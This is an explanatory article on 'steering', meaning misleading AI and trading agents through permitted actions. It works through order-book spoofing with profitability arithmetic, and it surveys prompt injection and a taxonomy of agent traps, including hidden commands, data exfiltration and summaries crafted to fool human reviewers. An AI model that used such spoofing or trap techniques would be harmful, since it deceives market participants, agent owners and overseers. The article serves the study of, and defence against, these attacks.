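# Steering AI agents with permitted actions that send misleading signals

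## What an AI agent sees and who can change it

An automated agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action by some rule, and carries it out without waiting for a person's approval. Examples include trading programs, shop-pricing software, self-driving cars and assistants built on language models. Anyone who can change what such a program observes has some influence over what it does. Other drivers influence a self-driving car this way, and other traders influence a trading program, usually by accident. In steering, an adversary does this deliberately, choosing actions that the rules allow for the response they will draw from a particular program, called the target agent.

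The problem has grown because agents now trade, buy, rank and negotiate in places where anyone may act. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that AI traffic to American retail sites was 91% higher than the year before. Agents still do very little of the buying. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of orders from them between Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026), compared with $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025.

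### The loop of observation and action

For example, an online shop might use a pricing program that checks rivals' listings every hour. The program finds the lowest rival price for a certain kettle, then posts either one cent less or $20, whichever is higher. If the cheapest rival asks $30, the program posts $29.99. Customers buy or stay away, rivals change their own prices, and the program checks again an hour later.

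The rule in the middle of this loop is the program's policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on agents that learn by trial and error, first defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Outside of board games, an agent rarely has access to all of that, so the survey then gives a more realistic version, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state and the policy maps observations to actions. (Strictly, the policy maps them to probabilities of actions, since it may choose at random, and it may use the whole history of observations, not only the latest.) In each turn of the loop, the environment's state produces an observation, the policy turns the observation into an action, and the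 action, together with whatever else is going on, produces the next state.

For the kettle program, the observation is a single number x, the lowest rival price, and the policy is π(x) = max(20, x − 0.01). A large neural network has a policy in the same sense, but it is too long to write on one line.

The number x omits much of the state, including how many kettles the cheapest rival has in stock and whether that rival wants to sell them. Suppose a reseller who wants cheap kettles lists two at $24. At its next check, the program posts $23.99, and the reseller buys forty. The listing is real, because anyone could buy the two kettles at $24 and the reseller would have to hand them over. The program reads the price and applies its rule correctly, but its owner takes in $240 less than the same forty kettles would have sold for an hour earlier.

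### Five places to intervene

The reseller had other ways of getting the program to post $23.99. An adversary can go after any of these:

- The model's weights, which are the learned numbers that fix a neural network's behaviour, or the code of a simpler program. Someone with access to the shop's server could change "subtract one cent" to "subtract six dollars".
- The training data. If the program had learned its rule from past sales, false sales records could teach it a bad one.
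- The instructions. The $20 floor is an instruction from the owner. Agents built on language models take theirs as ordinary text, which exposes them to prompt injection: text that an adversary leaves where the model will read it and take it for an instruction.
- The sensors. An adversary who controls the feed of rival prices could replace 30 with 24 on its way to the program, although nobody anywhere is selling a kettle for $24.
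- The world that the agent observes. Here somebody really is selling a kettle for $24.

Steering uses only the last of these, and only the part that an adversary can affect through actions open to any participant.

Tampering with a sensor is easy to confuse with changing the world, since the program receives the number 24 either way. Schott and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the true state changes. Tampering with an observation leaves the state as it was, so it has consequences only if it changes the agent's decision, while a change to the environment has consequences whether or not the agent responds. Their running example is a self-driving car that decides to change lanes. An adversary who corrupts the camera image doesn't move any cars, but one who alters the speed of the surrounding vehicles changes the actual traffic, which affects the rest of the journey.

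The survey's category is still much wider than steering, because the work it covers mostly takes place in simulators, where the adversary may do anything the simulator permits, including moving nearby vehicles directly or reversing the effect of the car's own steering. Another driver can slow down or close a gap, but can't do either of those things. Some real-world attacks change the world but still fall outside steering because the rules forbid them. For example, researchers have fooled cars' vision systems with specially designed patches on road signs, but no participant in traffic is permitted to deface a road sign.

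McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best attack on a target with a fixed policy is an ordinary planning problem, because the adversary can treat that policy as part of the environment. The time needed to compute the best attack grows manageably with the size of the problem. An adversary who does not know the policy can learn a good attack by interacting with the target and recording how it responds.

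The adversary in this proof can see and do much more than a kettle reseller could. It sees the true state and can alter the state, the observation, the action and the reward (the score a learning agent learns from). But McMahan and colleagues also confine it to a set of feasible manipulations, which can be as small as one likes. If that set includes only states that a participant could bring about by permitted moves, the result comes close to describing steering, at least for an adversary who can see enough. A real trader or shopkeeper sees less and would have to rely more on trial and error.

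### What an order book shows

Stock and futures exchanges are the clearest example of places where anyone may act and programs respond within a fraction of a second. Much of what people know about steering comes from these exchanges, so their vocabulary is worth learning.

A trader on a modern exchange usually sends in an order instead of bargaining with anyone. An order is a commitment to buy or sell up to a stated quantity at a stated price or better. If an order on the other side is already waiting at an acceptable price, the two trade at once at the waiting order's price. Otherwise the new order waits. Traders call an order that waits a limit order, and one that trades on arrival a market order. The order book lists all the limit orders waiting at a given moment, with their prices and quantities. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Limit order books* that more than half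 of the world's financial markets worked this way.

The bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, and the ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders. The spread is the gap between them, and the mid price is the point halfway. A trader who no longer wants to trade at the stated price withdraws the order, which is called a cancellation.

Gould and colleagues give an example of an order book with a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. Each row below starts from that book and shows the effect of one arriving order.

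| Arriving order | Bid | Ask | Spread | Does a trade occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | $1.53 | $0.03 | No |
| Buy 3 lots at $1.48 | $1.50 | $1.53 | $0.03 | No |
| Buy 3 lots at $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.53 | $0.02 | No |
| Sell 4 lots at $1.52 | $1.50 | $1.52 | $0.02 | No |
| Buy 3 lots at $1.55 | $1.50 | $1.54 | $0.04 | Yes |

The last order used up everything on offer at $1.53, so the ask moved to the next price in the queue. The buy order at $1.51 is more instructive because it changed the bid, the spread and the mid price for every program reading the book without a trade taking place.

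These numbers matter especially to market makers. In older markets, these were a handful of dealers who published the only prices at which anyone else could trade. An order book lets everyone post prices, and a market maker today is a trader, usually a program, that always offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. That difference can be tiny. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) reproduces a snapshot of Microsoft's order book with a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069, a spread of 0.7 cents. A small move in the price wipes out a margin like that. The market maker may be left holding unwanted shares, or may have been trading with people who had better information.

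### Why programs read the book

A market maker therefore needs some idea of where the price is about to go, and can get one from the order book by comparing the quantity waiting at the bid, B, with the quantity waiting at the ask, A. The usual measure is the imbalance, (B − A) / (B + A), which is close to −1 when nearly all the waiting quantity is for sale and close to +1 when nearly all of it is from buyers. The imbalance helps predict the next price move because the thinner queue tends to run out first, and the price then rises if that queue was the ask or falls if it was the bid.

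Suppose 300 shares are waiting on each side of the book above, at $1.50 and $1.53. The imbalance is zero. If a trader adds an order to buy 900 shares at $1.50, the imbalance rises to (1,200 − 300) / (1,200 + 300), or 0.6. Many programs also compute a micro-price, an estimate of fair value that weights each price by the quantity on the opposite side: (ask × B + bid × A) / (A + B). Here it rises from $1.515 to $1.524, again without a trade. *RL-Exec* (2025), which describes a learned agent for selling off bitcoin, gives both formulas and calls imbalance a strong predictor of short-term price movements.

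*Multi-dimensional queue-reactive model and signal-driven models* (2025) fitted a model to two French bank stocks, BNP Paribas and Société Générale, for each trading day of February 2022. For both stocks, when more shares were waiting at the ask than at the bid, the price tended to fall soon afterwards. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) accepts that this imbalance is correlated with the direction of the next price change, but builds a model to identify when it points the wrong way. A program that relies on imbalance will sometimes be wrong even if every order on the book is sincere.

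An agent reading an order book will also lack a good deal of information. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the American regulator of futures markets, notes that an order book generally uses anonymous bidding, so a program can read that 1,200 shares are waiting at $1.50 but not who wants them. Gould and colleagues describe "iceberg" orders, with which many exchanges let a trader display only part of the quantity on offer. Exchanges have never required the book to show traders' full intentions.

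Most exchanges fill orders at the same price in order of arrival, so sellers must trade against the 300 shares already there before they reach the 900 new ones. The new order may well never trade, but it counts in full towards the imbalance as soon as it arrives. Spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades against them, depends on this discrepancy.

### Why honest orders disappear too

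Cancellations don't reveal which orders are dishonest, because traders cancel nearly all orders. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, counted what happened to waiting orders in the last quarter of 2013. Their report, *Equity Market Speed Relative to Order Placement*, found that 95.6% of the events were cancellations, in full or in part, and 4.4% were trades. There were about ten cancellations for every trade among orders at the best price, 79 among orders up to half a percent away from it, and 117 among orders further out. *Fill Probabilities in a Limit Order Book with State-Dependent Stochastic Order Flows* (2024) found that traders cancelled about 99.9% of limit orders in each of four sampled weeks.

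Traders cancel limit orders mainly because a limit order is a standing offer to the whole market, and its price can become outdated. If a market maker is bidding $1.50 and news arrives that makes the share worth $1.45, the first person to notice will sell at $1.50. The market maker has to cancel the bid and post a lower one before that happens, then revise it again when more news arrives. A program that revises both its prices fifty times between trades makes a hundred cancellations that are not meant to mislead anyone. Gould and colleagues mention other causes of cancellations, including programs that submit orders and withdraw them at once to search for hidden quantities, and a currency platform that cancels all outstanding orders at five o'clock each day.

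Citadel Securities' *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid-Ask Spreads* (2021) argues that automated traders should be free to cancel orders because they can quote narrower spreads when they can update their prices quickly. Citadel Securities is a market maker and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but figures from the SEC, which has no such interest, fit the explanation fairly well. The SEC's *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* (2013) compared ordinary stocks with exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that track a basket of other assets. The fair price of such a fund shifts whenever anything in the basket does, so these products should have far more cancellation if honest repricing drives it. In the second quarter of 2013, 3.2% of the displayed order volume in stocks ended in a trade, compared with 0.24% in exchange-traded products. The SEC's staff offered repricing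 as a possible cause but did not test it against others.

Whatever the exact mix of reasons, cancelling an order is very weak evidence about why the trader placed it. A surveillance system that treated every cancelled order as suspect would have to investigate almost the entire market.

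## When a permitted action becomes a deceptive signal

A spoofer who cancels a bid they always planned to cancel sends the exchange the same message as a market maker who cancels one because news has arrived. A definition of steering therefore has to cover the action, what the target agent observed, how it responded and why the adversary acted.

### The four conditions

An adversary steers a target agent when four things are true:

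1. The rules allow the adversary's action.
2. The agent's observation truly records that action.
3. The agent draws a false conclusion from the observation, or makes a harmful response to it.
4. The adversary chose the action for the sake of that response.

Let s be the state of the world and P(s) the set of actions that the rules allow the adversary to take in that state. The adversary takes an action b, and the world moves to a new state s′. The target observes x = O(s′), where O is the observation function, and responds with r = π(x), where π is its policy. The response is worth V(s′, r) to the target's owner and U(s′, r) to the adversary.

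| Condition | In symbols | The kettle reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed action | b is in P(s) | Anyone may list two kettles at $24 |
| True record | x = O(s′), and nobody has altered O or x | The listing exists, and the program reads 24 |
| Harmful response | V(s′, r) < V(s′, r*), where r* is what the owner would choose knowing all of s′ | An owner who knew that only two kettles were on offer would have stayed at $29.99 |
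| Chosen for the response | If the response were r whatever the adversary did, some other action in P(s) would have a higher U than b | If the program were going to post $23.99 anyway, the reseller would not have bothered with the listing |

Here, "allowed" describes an action regardless of its purpose. Any trader may place an order to buy 900 shares, so the order is in P(s), even if the law forbids placing it while planning to cancel it. If purpose counted, the definition would exclude spoofing wherever the law bans it.

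The comparison with r* adapts a test from *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022). The test is whether the target would act differently if it could see the truth. The paper also proves that nobody can deceive an agent about a variable it observes directly. Steering likewise requires something the target can't observe, which in an order book is usually the trader's intentions.

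Under the test of purpose in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), an agent intends an effect if it would have decided differently had the effect already been in place. Because the test concerns behaviour, it also works for an adversary that is a program.

### Neighbouring kinds of manipulation

Sensor tampering violates the requirement that the record be true, because x no longer equals O(s′). Data poisoning changes the policy π, whereas someone steering the agent leaves π unchanged and looks for an input that produces the wanted output. This distinction is less clear for an agent that keeps learning, since a real purchase can later become part of its training data.

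Prompt injection is harder to separate from deceptive signals. If a shop lets anyone post reviews, and a review contains an instruction to the shopping agent, the text is on the page and the agent reads it correctly. Its error is to treat a stranger's words as an instruction from its owner. If its designers could make sure that it never obeyed text it found on a page, prompt injection would stop working, but two kettles at $24 would still lower the price. *AgentLSD* (2026), a benchmark that plants traps in the tasks of AI security agents, similarly distinguishes traps meant to get an agent to follow an instruction from traps that fabricate evidence or push it towards a wrong hypothesis. It arranges them on a spectrum, which seems right, since a web page can do both.

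Ordinary competition also changes what rivals do, and often hurts them. Suppose a competitor finds a cheaper factory and permanently cuts its kettle price to $24. The pricing program lowers its price too, and its owner earns less, but an owner who knew everything would probably have done the same. The competitor cut its price to sell kettles, and would have preferred that nobody respond. Biologists make a related distinction between signals and cues. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a signal as something whose function is to alter others' behaviour to the signaller's benefit, and a cue as something that others can merely make use of, such as a limp that helps a wolf choose which deer to chase. Most prices and orders are closer to cues.

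Some competitive moves are meant to produce a response. A chess player sacrifices a knight to force a reply, and a large shop advertises its low costs so that smaller shops stay away. If the costs really are low, staying away is the smaller shops' best response even with full information, so the large shop has not steered them.

### Steering among the agent traps

In March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI Agent Traps*, which classifies the ways an environment can be turned against an AI agent. They define a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that is designed to misdirect or exploit an agent that interacts with it. They group traps into six classes, according to the part of the agent's operation that each trap attacks.

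| Class of trap | Target | Typical example | Overlap with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands hidden in a page's code | None: prompt injection |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Calling a product "the industry-standard solution" | Partial: framing may qualify, disguised commands do not |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements planted in a database the agent consults | Slight: only where real interactions do the teaching |
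| Behavioural control | Action | A message telling the agent to send out private data | None: prompt injection |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A signal that sends every agent after the same scarce resource | Large, if the signal is real |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Summaries written to get tired reviewers to approve | None: the target is a person |

Systemic traps are the closest to steering because they work through agents' responses to shared observations. One variety uses a pricing pattern on a dominant platform to coordinate competing pricing programs, which learn to keep their prices high. The prices are real, and no agent receives a command. But several of the paper's other systemic examples rely on falsehoods, including a fabricated financial report and traffic data from non-existent "ghost riders".

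The evidence is also thinnest for systemic traps. For hidden commands, Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment on 280 web pages in which the commands changed a model's summary in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. They call systemic traps a more theoretical threat and expect it to grow along with economies of agents. Franklin made a stronger claim in a post on X, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*: "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks." The paper itself, however, describes one systemic trap, in which an attacker splits a malicious message among several agents, as "currently more hypothetical".

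Franklin and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish active traps from "passive adversarial examples", content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations. Steering fits neither category neatly. The adversary is active, but it only places an ordinary order or listing, which the agent misreads because of its own limitations.

### Four hard cases

A poker bluff is an example of steering. A player with a weak hand bets heavily to make a poker program fold a better hand. The bet is legal and the program records it correctly, but the program folds and loses the pot. The fold is hard to call clearly harmful, though, because a good program accounts for bluffing and folding may still be the right decision.

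A war game from Ward and colleagues' 2023 paper makes the difficulty precise. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender chooses to defend or retreat, and then an attacker decides whether to attack. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak defender or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The defender scores 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

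In one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only those who retreat. A weak defender scores 2 by bluffing and 1 by retreating and being attacked. If the attacker were never going to attack, the weak defender would retreat and score 3, so its bluff passes the test of purpose. Because every defender defends, the attacker can't tell which are weak. It scores 0.9 on average by holding back and would score 0.1 by attacking, so holding back against those who defend is the right policy, even though it is the wrong response to each weak defender. The definition of steering applies to the single response, so one successful bluff doesn't show that the policy needs fixing.

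An army may lawfully park inflatable tanks in a field so that the enemy's targeting program wastes missiles on them. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in Price (2020), permits ruses of war and gives decoys as an example. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means leading the adversary to trust that the law of war protects someone, with intent to betray that trust. A soldier commits perfidy if he waves a white flag and then opens fire on those who come to accept the surrender.

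Both cases make it hard to say what counts as "allowed". Any soldier may wave a white flag, and doing so is a crime only if the soldier plans to betray the surrender, much as an order is spoofing only if the trader plans to cancel it. Under the definition above, the decoy and the false surrender are both steering, but the law permits only the decoy.

Lawyers disagree about how the law applies when the flag fools only a program. Price argues that "confidence" means human trust and that computers have no beliefs. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, took the opposite view of an attack in which officials' pacemakers accept malware as a genuine update. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), Velenczei considered a weapon programmed to hold fire at a white flag and concluded that, on current understandings, AI can hardly be deceived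 in the sense that the treaty requires. Velenczei, Samuel White and Jonathan Kwik later argued for a broader reading in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), under which a system that holds its fire because of a signal of protection has relied on the signal, whatever goes on inside it.

The artist Simon Weckert took a handcart full of 99 smartphones along empty streets in Berlin. Google Maps estimates traffic from the positions and speeds of phones, so it turned the streets from green to red. Each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation, and the false jam appeared only while the cart was moving, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). 9to5Google's *Google Maps 'hack' uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reported that the street went back to normal if a car using Maps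 drove past at normal speed.

Whether the record was true in this case depends on how the observation is read. It was true if it means "99 phones are moving along this street at walking pace", but false if it means "99 drivers are stuck on this street". The first reading is better, because Weckert supplied the phones and Google's software inferred the drivers. Ghost riders differ from the cart because they report positions where there is no phone.

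Weckert told Android Authority that he got the idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where he saw Maps display a "super huge traffic jam" without a car nearby. The crowd had led Maps to the same false conclusion as his cart later did, but the demonstrators had not meant to mislead Google. Google responded to the cart with good humour, saying that Maps could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

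**A sincere discount.** A shop has two kettles left and prices them at $24 to clear the shelf. The pricing program responds exactly as it did to the reseller, and its owner earns six dollars less on every kettle until the next check. This case meets every condition for deception except purpose, because the shop didn't cut its price to mislead the program. Ward and colleagues give a similar example in which a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield but noise garbles the message, so the submarine misleads the receiver without deceiving it.

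But motives can be mixed. The shop might have cut its price to $27 to clear the shelf, then gone down to $24 because it knew what the program would do. The test of purpose can handle this if applied separately to the last three dollars. That requires knowing what the shop would otherwise have done, which the program can't learn from the listing. Courts face the same difficulty in establishing a trader's intent.

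### Does deception require intent?

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing a false belief. This excludes most deception by animals. Some fireflies, for example, mislead their prey with evolved signals, presumably without intending to. Under functional definitions, which don't require intention, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver in a way that benefits the sender.

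*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adopts a functional definition for AI systems. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits or could benefit the sender, if that action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and if that belief doesn't match the sender's own. This definition is attractive when the sender is a program. If a trading program learned by trial and error that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them makes money, nobody would have to settle whether it meant to fool anyone.

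Applied to a single signal, though, a functional definition can count an accident as deception. The shop with two kettles left benefits from a misleading signal if its rival sells out at a loss, even though the shop was only clearing a shelf. To exclude such lucky errors, Chen and colleagues require a pattern in which the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, recurs in similar situations, and demonstrably changes what the receiver does. A reseller whose $24 listings appear whenever it needs stock would soon meet that standard, while a single clearance sale wouldn't.

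Philosophers have criticised definitions of deception as both too broad and too narrow. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, argues that some functional theories count perfectly cooperative signalling as deception. Krstić (2023), in *We should move on from signalling-based analyses of biological deception*, points out that a deceiver may send no signal, and prefers to call something deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. The conditions for steering avoid both problems because they require a harmful or mistaken response and allow b to be a decision to do nothing, such as not placing an expected order.

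Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition still requires intention but defines it by behaviour, which removes much of the disagreement. The sender must intend to bring about the target's decision, and the target must believe something false that the sender does not believe. They also define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. They admit that behaviour may not always be enough to identify intention or belief.

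By that standard, the kettle program can't be deceived about its rival's stock, because its rule doesn't use the quantity and would produce the same action whatever the quantity was. Although the program holds no false belief about the stock, it still loses its owner $240. The definition of steering therefore has to include harmful responses as well as false conclusions.

### The argument from permission

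A reseller caught doing this might reply that every act was permitted, so the agent was not wronged. Whether a program can be wronged at all is doubtful, so the argument is more interesting if it concerns the owner. It then has four premises:

1. Every action the adversary took was allowed.
2. Everything the agent observed was true.
3. The owner chose the policy that turned those observations into a loss.
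4. Allowed actions and true observations cannot wrong someone whose own policy produced the loss.

The first premise is ambiguous because "allowed" can describe a type of action or a particular act done for a particular purpose. Any trader may place an order, and any soldier may wave a white flag, but that doesn't show that a particular order or flag was permissible given its purpose. A spoofer therefore can't establish the premise by listing valid orders. The premise does hold where no rule mentions purpose, as may well be the case for a kettle listing.

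The second premise may be true and still not help. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts true but misleading statements, actions that convey a false impression, and the deliberate withholding of information as deception. The adversary can answer that competitors owe each other no explanations, and that nobody ever promised an order book would show anyone's plans. That is a fair answer to a charge of concealment, but a weaker one from someone who created the misleading appearance and then traded on it.

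As for the third premise, the owner did choose the policy and should bear some responsibility for a bad one. The law of war is similar for those who fall for a ruse. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack* notes that countermeasures don't reduce the attacking side's duties to discriminate between targets and take precautions. But the owner's responsibility doesn't cancel that of whoever sent the misleading signal. The Lieber Institute article also explains that if the whole loss falls on the target, armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore signals of protection, because the more faithfully a weapon respects those signals, the easier it is to exploit. A pricing program that reliably matches real offers has a milder version of the same problem.

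The fourth premise fails most often, because permission from whoever wrote the rules is different from acceptance by the people who bear the loss. Poker players know that others will bluff, and they intend to bluff too. An owner who enters a program in a poker game has also accepted bluffing, and has no complaint when a bluff makes the program fold the better hand. A driver whom Google Maps sends on a longer route because of a cart full of phones has not accepted being misled, even if every phone reported its true location.

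## Spoofing with orders placed to be cancelled

American law has forbidden spoofing on futures exchanges since 2010. A spoofer places a large order intending to cancel it, waits for other traders' programs to respond, trades with them on the other side of the order book, and then cancels the large order. Every step uses an ordinary kind of order, and the whole sequence can take less than a second.

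### A false bid, step by step

Suppose a share has a bid of $100.00 and an ask of $100.02, with 50 units waiting at each price. The 50 at the ask belong to the spoofer, who really wants to sell them. The target agent is a program that has to buy 50 units during the day. It can join the queue at the bid and wait for someone to sell to it, or it can pay the ask at once. It pays the ask only when the micro-price, its estimate of fair value, is within a fifth of a cent of the ask, because the price then seems about to rise.

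1. At the start, the estimate is (100.00 × 50 + 100.02 × 50) / 100, or 100.01. That is a full cent below the ask, so the agent waits.
2. The spoofer places a bid for 450 more units at $100.00. The bid now has 500 units, and the estimate rises to (100.00 × 50 + 100.02 × 500) / 550, or about 100.018.
3. The estimate is now close enough to the ask, and the agent buys the spoofer's 50 units at $100.02.
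4. The spoofer cancels the bid for 450.

Once another seller offers 50 units at $100.02, the agent's formula gives $100.01 again. The agent has paid a cent per unit more than its estimate of the share's value. The false bid was binding while it stood, since anyone could have sold the spoofer 450 units at $100.00.

A spoofer who wants to buy does the reverse and places a large false order to sell. In layering, which Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe as similar to spoofing, the trader places a relatively large number of orders on one side of the book. If the target reads several price levels, not only the best one, the spoofer can also place the false bid slightly below the best bid, where other buyers' orders would be filled first.

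### When a false order pays

The danger for the spoofer is that somebody accepts the false bid. Let q be the size of the genuine order and Δ the extra price per unit that the spoofer gets by misleading the target. Let Q be the size of the false order, p the chance that it trades before the spoofer can cancel it, and ℓ the loss per unit if it does. Spoofing pays on average if

q × Δ > p × Q × ℓ

In the example, the spoofer gains 50 cents by selling 50 units for a cent more than they are worth. If the false bid trades, the spoofer is left with 450 unwanted units. If the price has fallen by then and they sell for $99.98 each, the spoofer loses two cents per unit, or $9 in all. Spoofing is then profitable on average if p, the probability that the false bid trades, is below 0.50 / 9, or about 5.6%.

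This assumes that the target always responds and that a fill takes the whole false order. If the target responded only half the time, the break-even chance would halve to 2.8%. It would be much higher if most fills took only a small part of the false order.

The size of the false order matters too, as the table shows for the same book.

| Units in the false bid | Agent's estimate | Gap to the ask | Break-even chance of a fill, if the agent buys |
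|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0100 | 1.00 cents | – |
| 50 | 100.0133 | 0.67 cents | 50% |
| 150 | 100.0160 | 0.40 cents | 16.7% |
| 450 | 100.0182 | 0.18 cents | 5.6% |
| 950 | 100.0190 | 0.10 cents | 2.6% |

The estimate cannot exceed the ask, so each additional unit moves it less, while the possible loss grows in proportion to the order's size. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) found a similar limit in a simulated market where 1,000 traders ignored the balance of the order book and ten fast traders traded on it. Over 1,160 simulated days, spoofing harmed the ten fast traders, and larger false orders harmed them more, up to a certain size.

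*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) estimates p, the chance that an order at the best price trades within a given time, using data on six Nasdaq stocks from April 2023. When most of the waiting quantity was on the buy side, a bid had a 0.5% chance of trading within half a second for Cisco, 5.2% for Apple and 14.8% for Tesla. If the other numbers in the example held, a false bid that stood for half a second would be profitable in four of the six stocks. At one second it would be profitable only in Cisco and Intel, and at five seconds in none of them.

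That comparison is rough, because spreads differ between stocks and a bid for 450 units would seldom trade in full. But it suggests why spoofers rely on fast programs.

The same data show what a spoofer stands to gain, because traders' behaviour varied greatly with the balance of the book. Traders placed 0.53 market orders per second to buy Apple shares when the book was heavy with bids, 0.18 when it was balanced, and 0.06 when it was heavy with offers. Most of those bids were presumably sincere, so the figures don't prove that a false bid would draw the same response.

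### Traders who learn from the book

Reading the order book exposes a trader to spoofing, but it also benefits that trader and others. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) built a simulated market to measure both effects. It had 28 or 65 ordinary traders, who arrived at random over 10,000 time steps to buy or sell one unit of a single security. The security's true value fluctuated around 100,000, and each trader received only a noisy observation of it.

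Some traders, which the paper calls zero-intelligence traders, ignored the order book and set prices using their own estimate of the value and a random profit margin. Others, the learners, used recent orders to estimate f(P), the chance that an order at price P would trade. A learner buying an asset it valued at v chose the P that gave the highest (v − P) × f(P). When calculating f(P) for a bid, it counted a past bid as a failure if that bid had been too low to trade. A large false bid therefore lowers f(P) at prices up to that bid, and the learner responds by bidding higher.

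Each trader could use one of seven zero-intelligence strategies or four learning strategies. Wang and her co-authors ran thousands of simulations for each combination of strategies they examined and looked for approximate equilibria, in which no trader could do better by switching to another available strategy. They repeated this in nine environments, which differed in how much the true value moved and how noisy the observations were.

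Without a spoofer, at least some traders chose to learn from the order book in most environments. With 28 traders, small movements in value and accurate observations, between 88% and 98% of traders were learners. Traders achieved about 99% of the maximum possible gains from trade, compared with 92% when nobody was allowed to learn from the book. Prices were also generally closer to the true value when traders could learn. There were a few exceptions, such as two markets of 65 traders with very noisy observations, where traders gained more in total if they all ignored the book.

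Wang and colleagues then added a spoofer, who from step 1,000 kept a bid for 200 units just below the best bid. Without this bid, the book was 12 units deep on each side with 28 traders, and 30 deep with 65. The false bid never traded, because the spoofer could react instantly and ordinary traders dealt in single units, so p in the break-even condition was zero.

Prices rose in every market that had learners. In markets with 28 traders, the learners lost a combined 184 on average, while the traders who ignored the order book gained a combined 19. The spoofer made no trades in these runs, so nobody gained the other 165. It was lost because the misled learners' bids made the market worse at matching buyers with sellers.

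The spoofer's own profit was much smaller. In a separate test, a trader bought one unit cheaply, spoofed for 1,000 steps and then sold it, for an average profit of 206.1, compared with 201.8 for a trader who did the same without spoofing. Spoofing lasted much longer in the first test, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they show that a spoofer can do considerable damage without making much money.

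### What happens when traders adapt

The learners in those tests kept the strategies they had chosen without the spoofer. When Wang and colleagues let everyone choose again with the spoofer present, some of the learners stopped using the order book. Ranges in the table below cover several equilibria of the same market.

| Market | Learners, without and with a spoofer | Traders' total gains, without and with a spoofer |
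|---|---|---|
| 28 traders, small movements, accurate observations | 88–98%, then 78% | 18,198–18,246, then 18,076 |
| 65 traders, medium movements, medium noise | 56%, then 52% | 42,745–42,807, then 42,624 |
| 65 traders, large movements, medium noise | 32–37%, then 0% | 42,144–42,383, then 40,091 |
| 65 traders, large movements, heavy noise | 89%, then 71% | 42,981, then 43,143 |

In most markets the learners remained in the majority or close to it, because reading a partly false order book was still better than ignoring it, so the spoofer still had traders to mislead. In the market where every trader stopped reading the book, nobody could be spoofed any longer, but total gains fell by about 5%, by far the largest loss in the table.

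A learner can do better than that by ignoring only part of the book. Wang and her co-authors let learners ignore one price level. Without a spoofer, ignoring the best prices reduced a learner's average payoff from 658 to 650 in the market best suited to learning, but ignoring the second-best level did not measurably reduce it. The spoofer usually placed its false bids at that second level. Once learners could ignore it, spoofing no longer significantly reduced traders' total gains.

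The spoofer could respond by moving the false bid further down, but this reduced spoofing's extra profit against ordinary learners in the same market from 42 to 11. The result is encouraging, but the spoofer had only a few strategies to choose from, and a real one might find a better response.

Wang and colleagues also tested an exchange that hides the best few price levels from all traders. Hiding one or two levels made spoofing rarer in most settings, and it raised traders' total gains where the true value moved by small or moderate amounts. Where the value moved a lot, the hidden orders were out of date by the time traders saw them, and hiding them did more harm than good. A spoofer could send small test orders to uncover the hidden prices, but some of these orders would trade by accident, and the effort and risk generally outweighed the gain.

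The number of other traders also matters. In the simulations above, the false bid raised prices more with 28 traders than with 65. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this directly and found that spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm to others in highly liquid markets, where it is easy to trade without moving the price.

### Why spoofing survives among rational traders

One might object that these traders are not very clever. They choose from eleven fixed strategies, none of which involves checking whether a particular bid is false. A fully rational trader might discount suspicious orders until spoofing stopped working.

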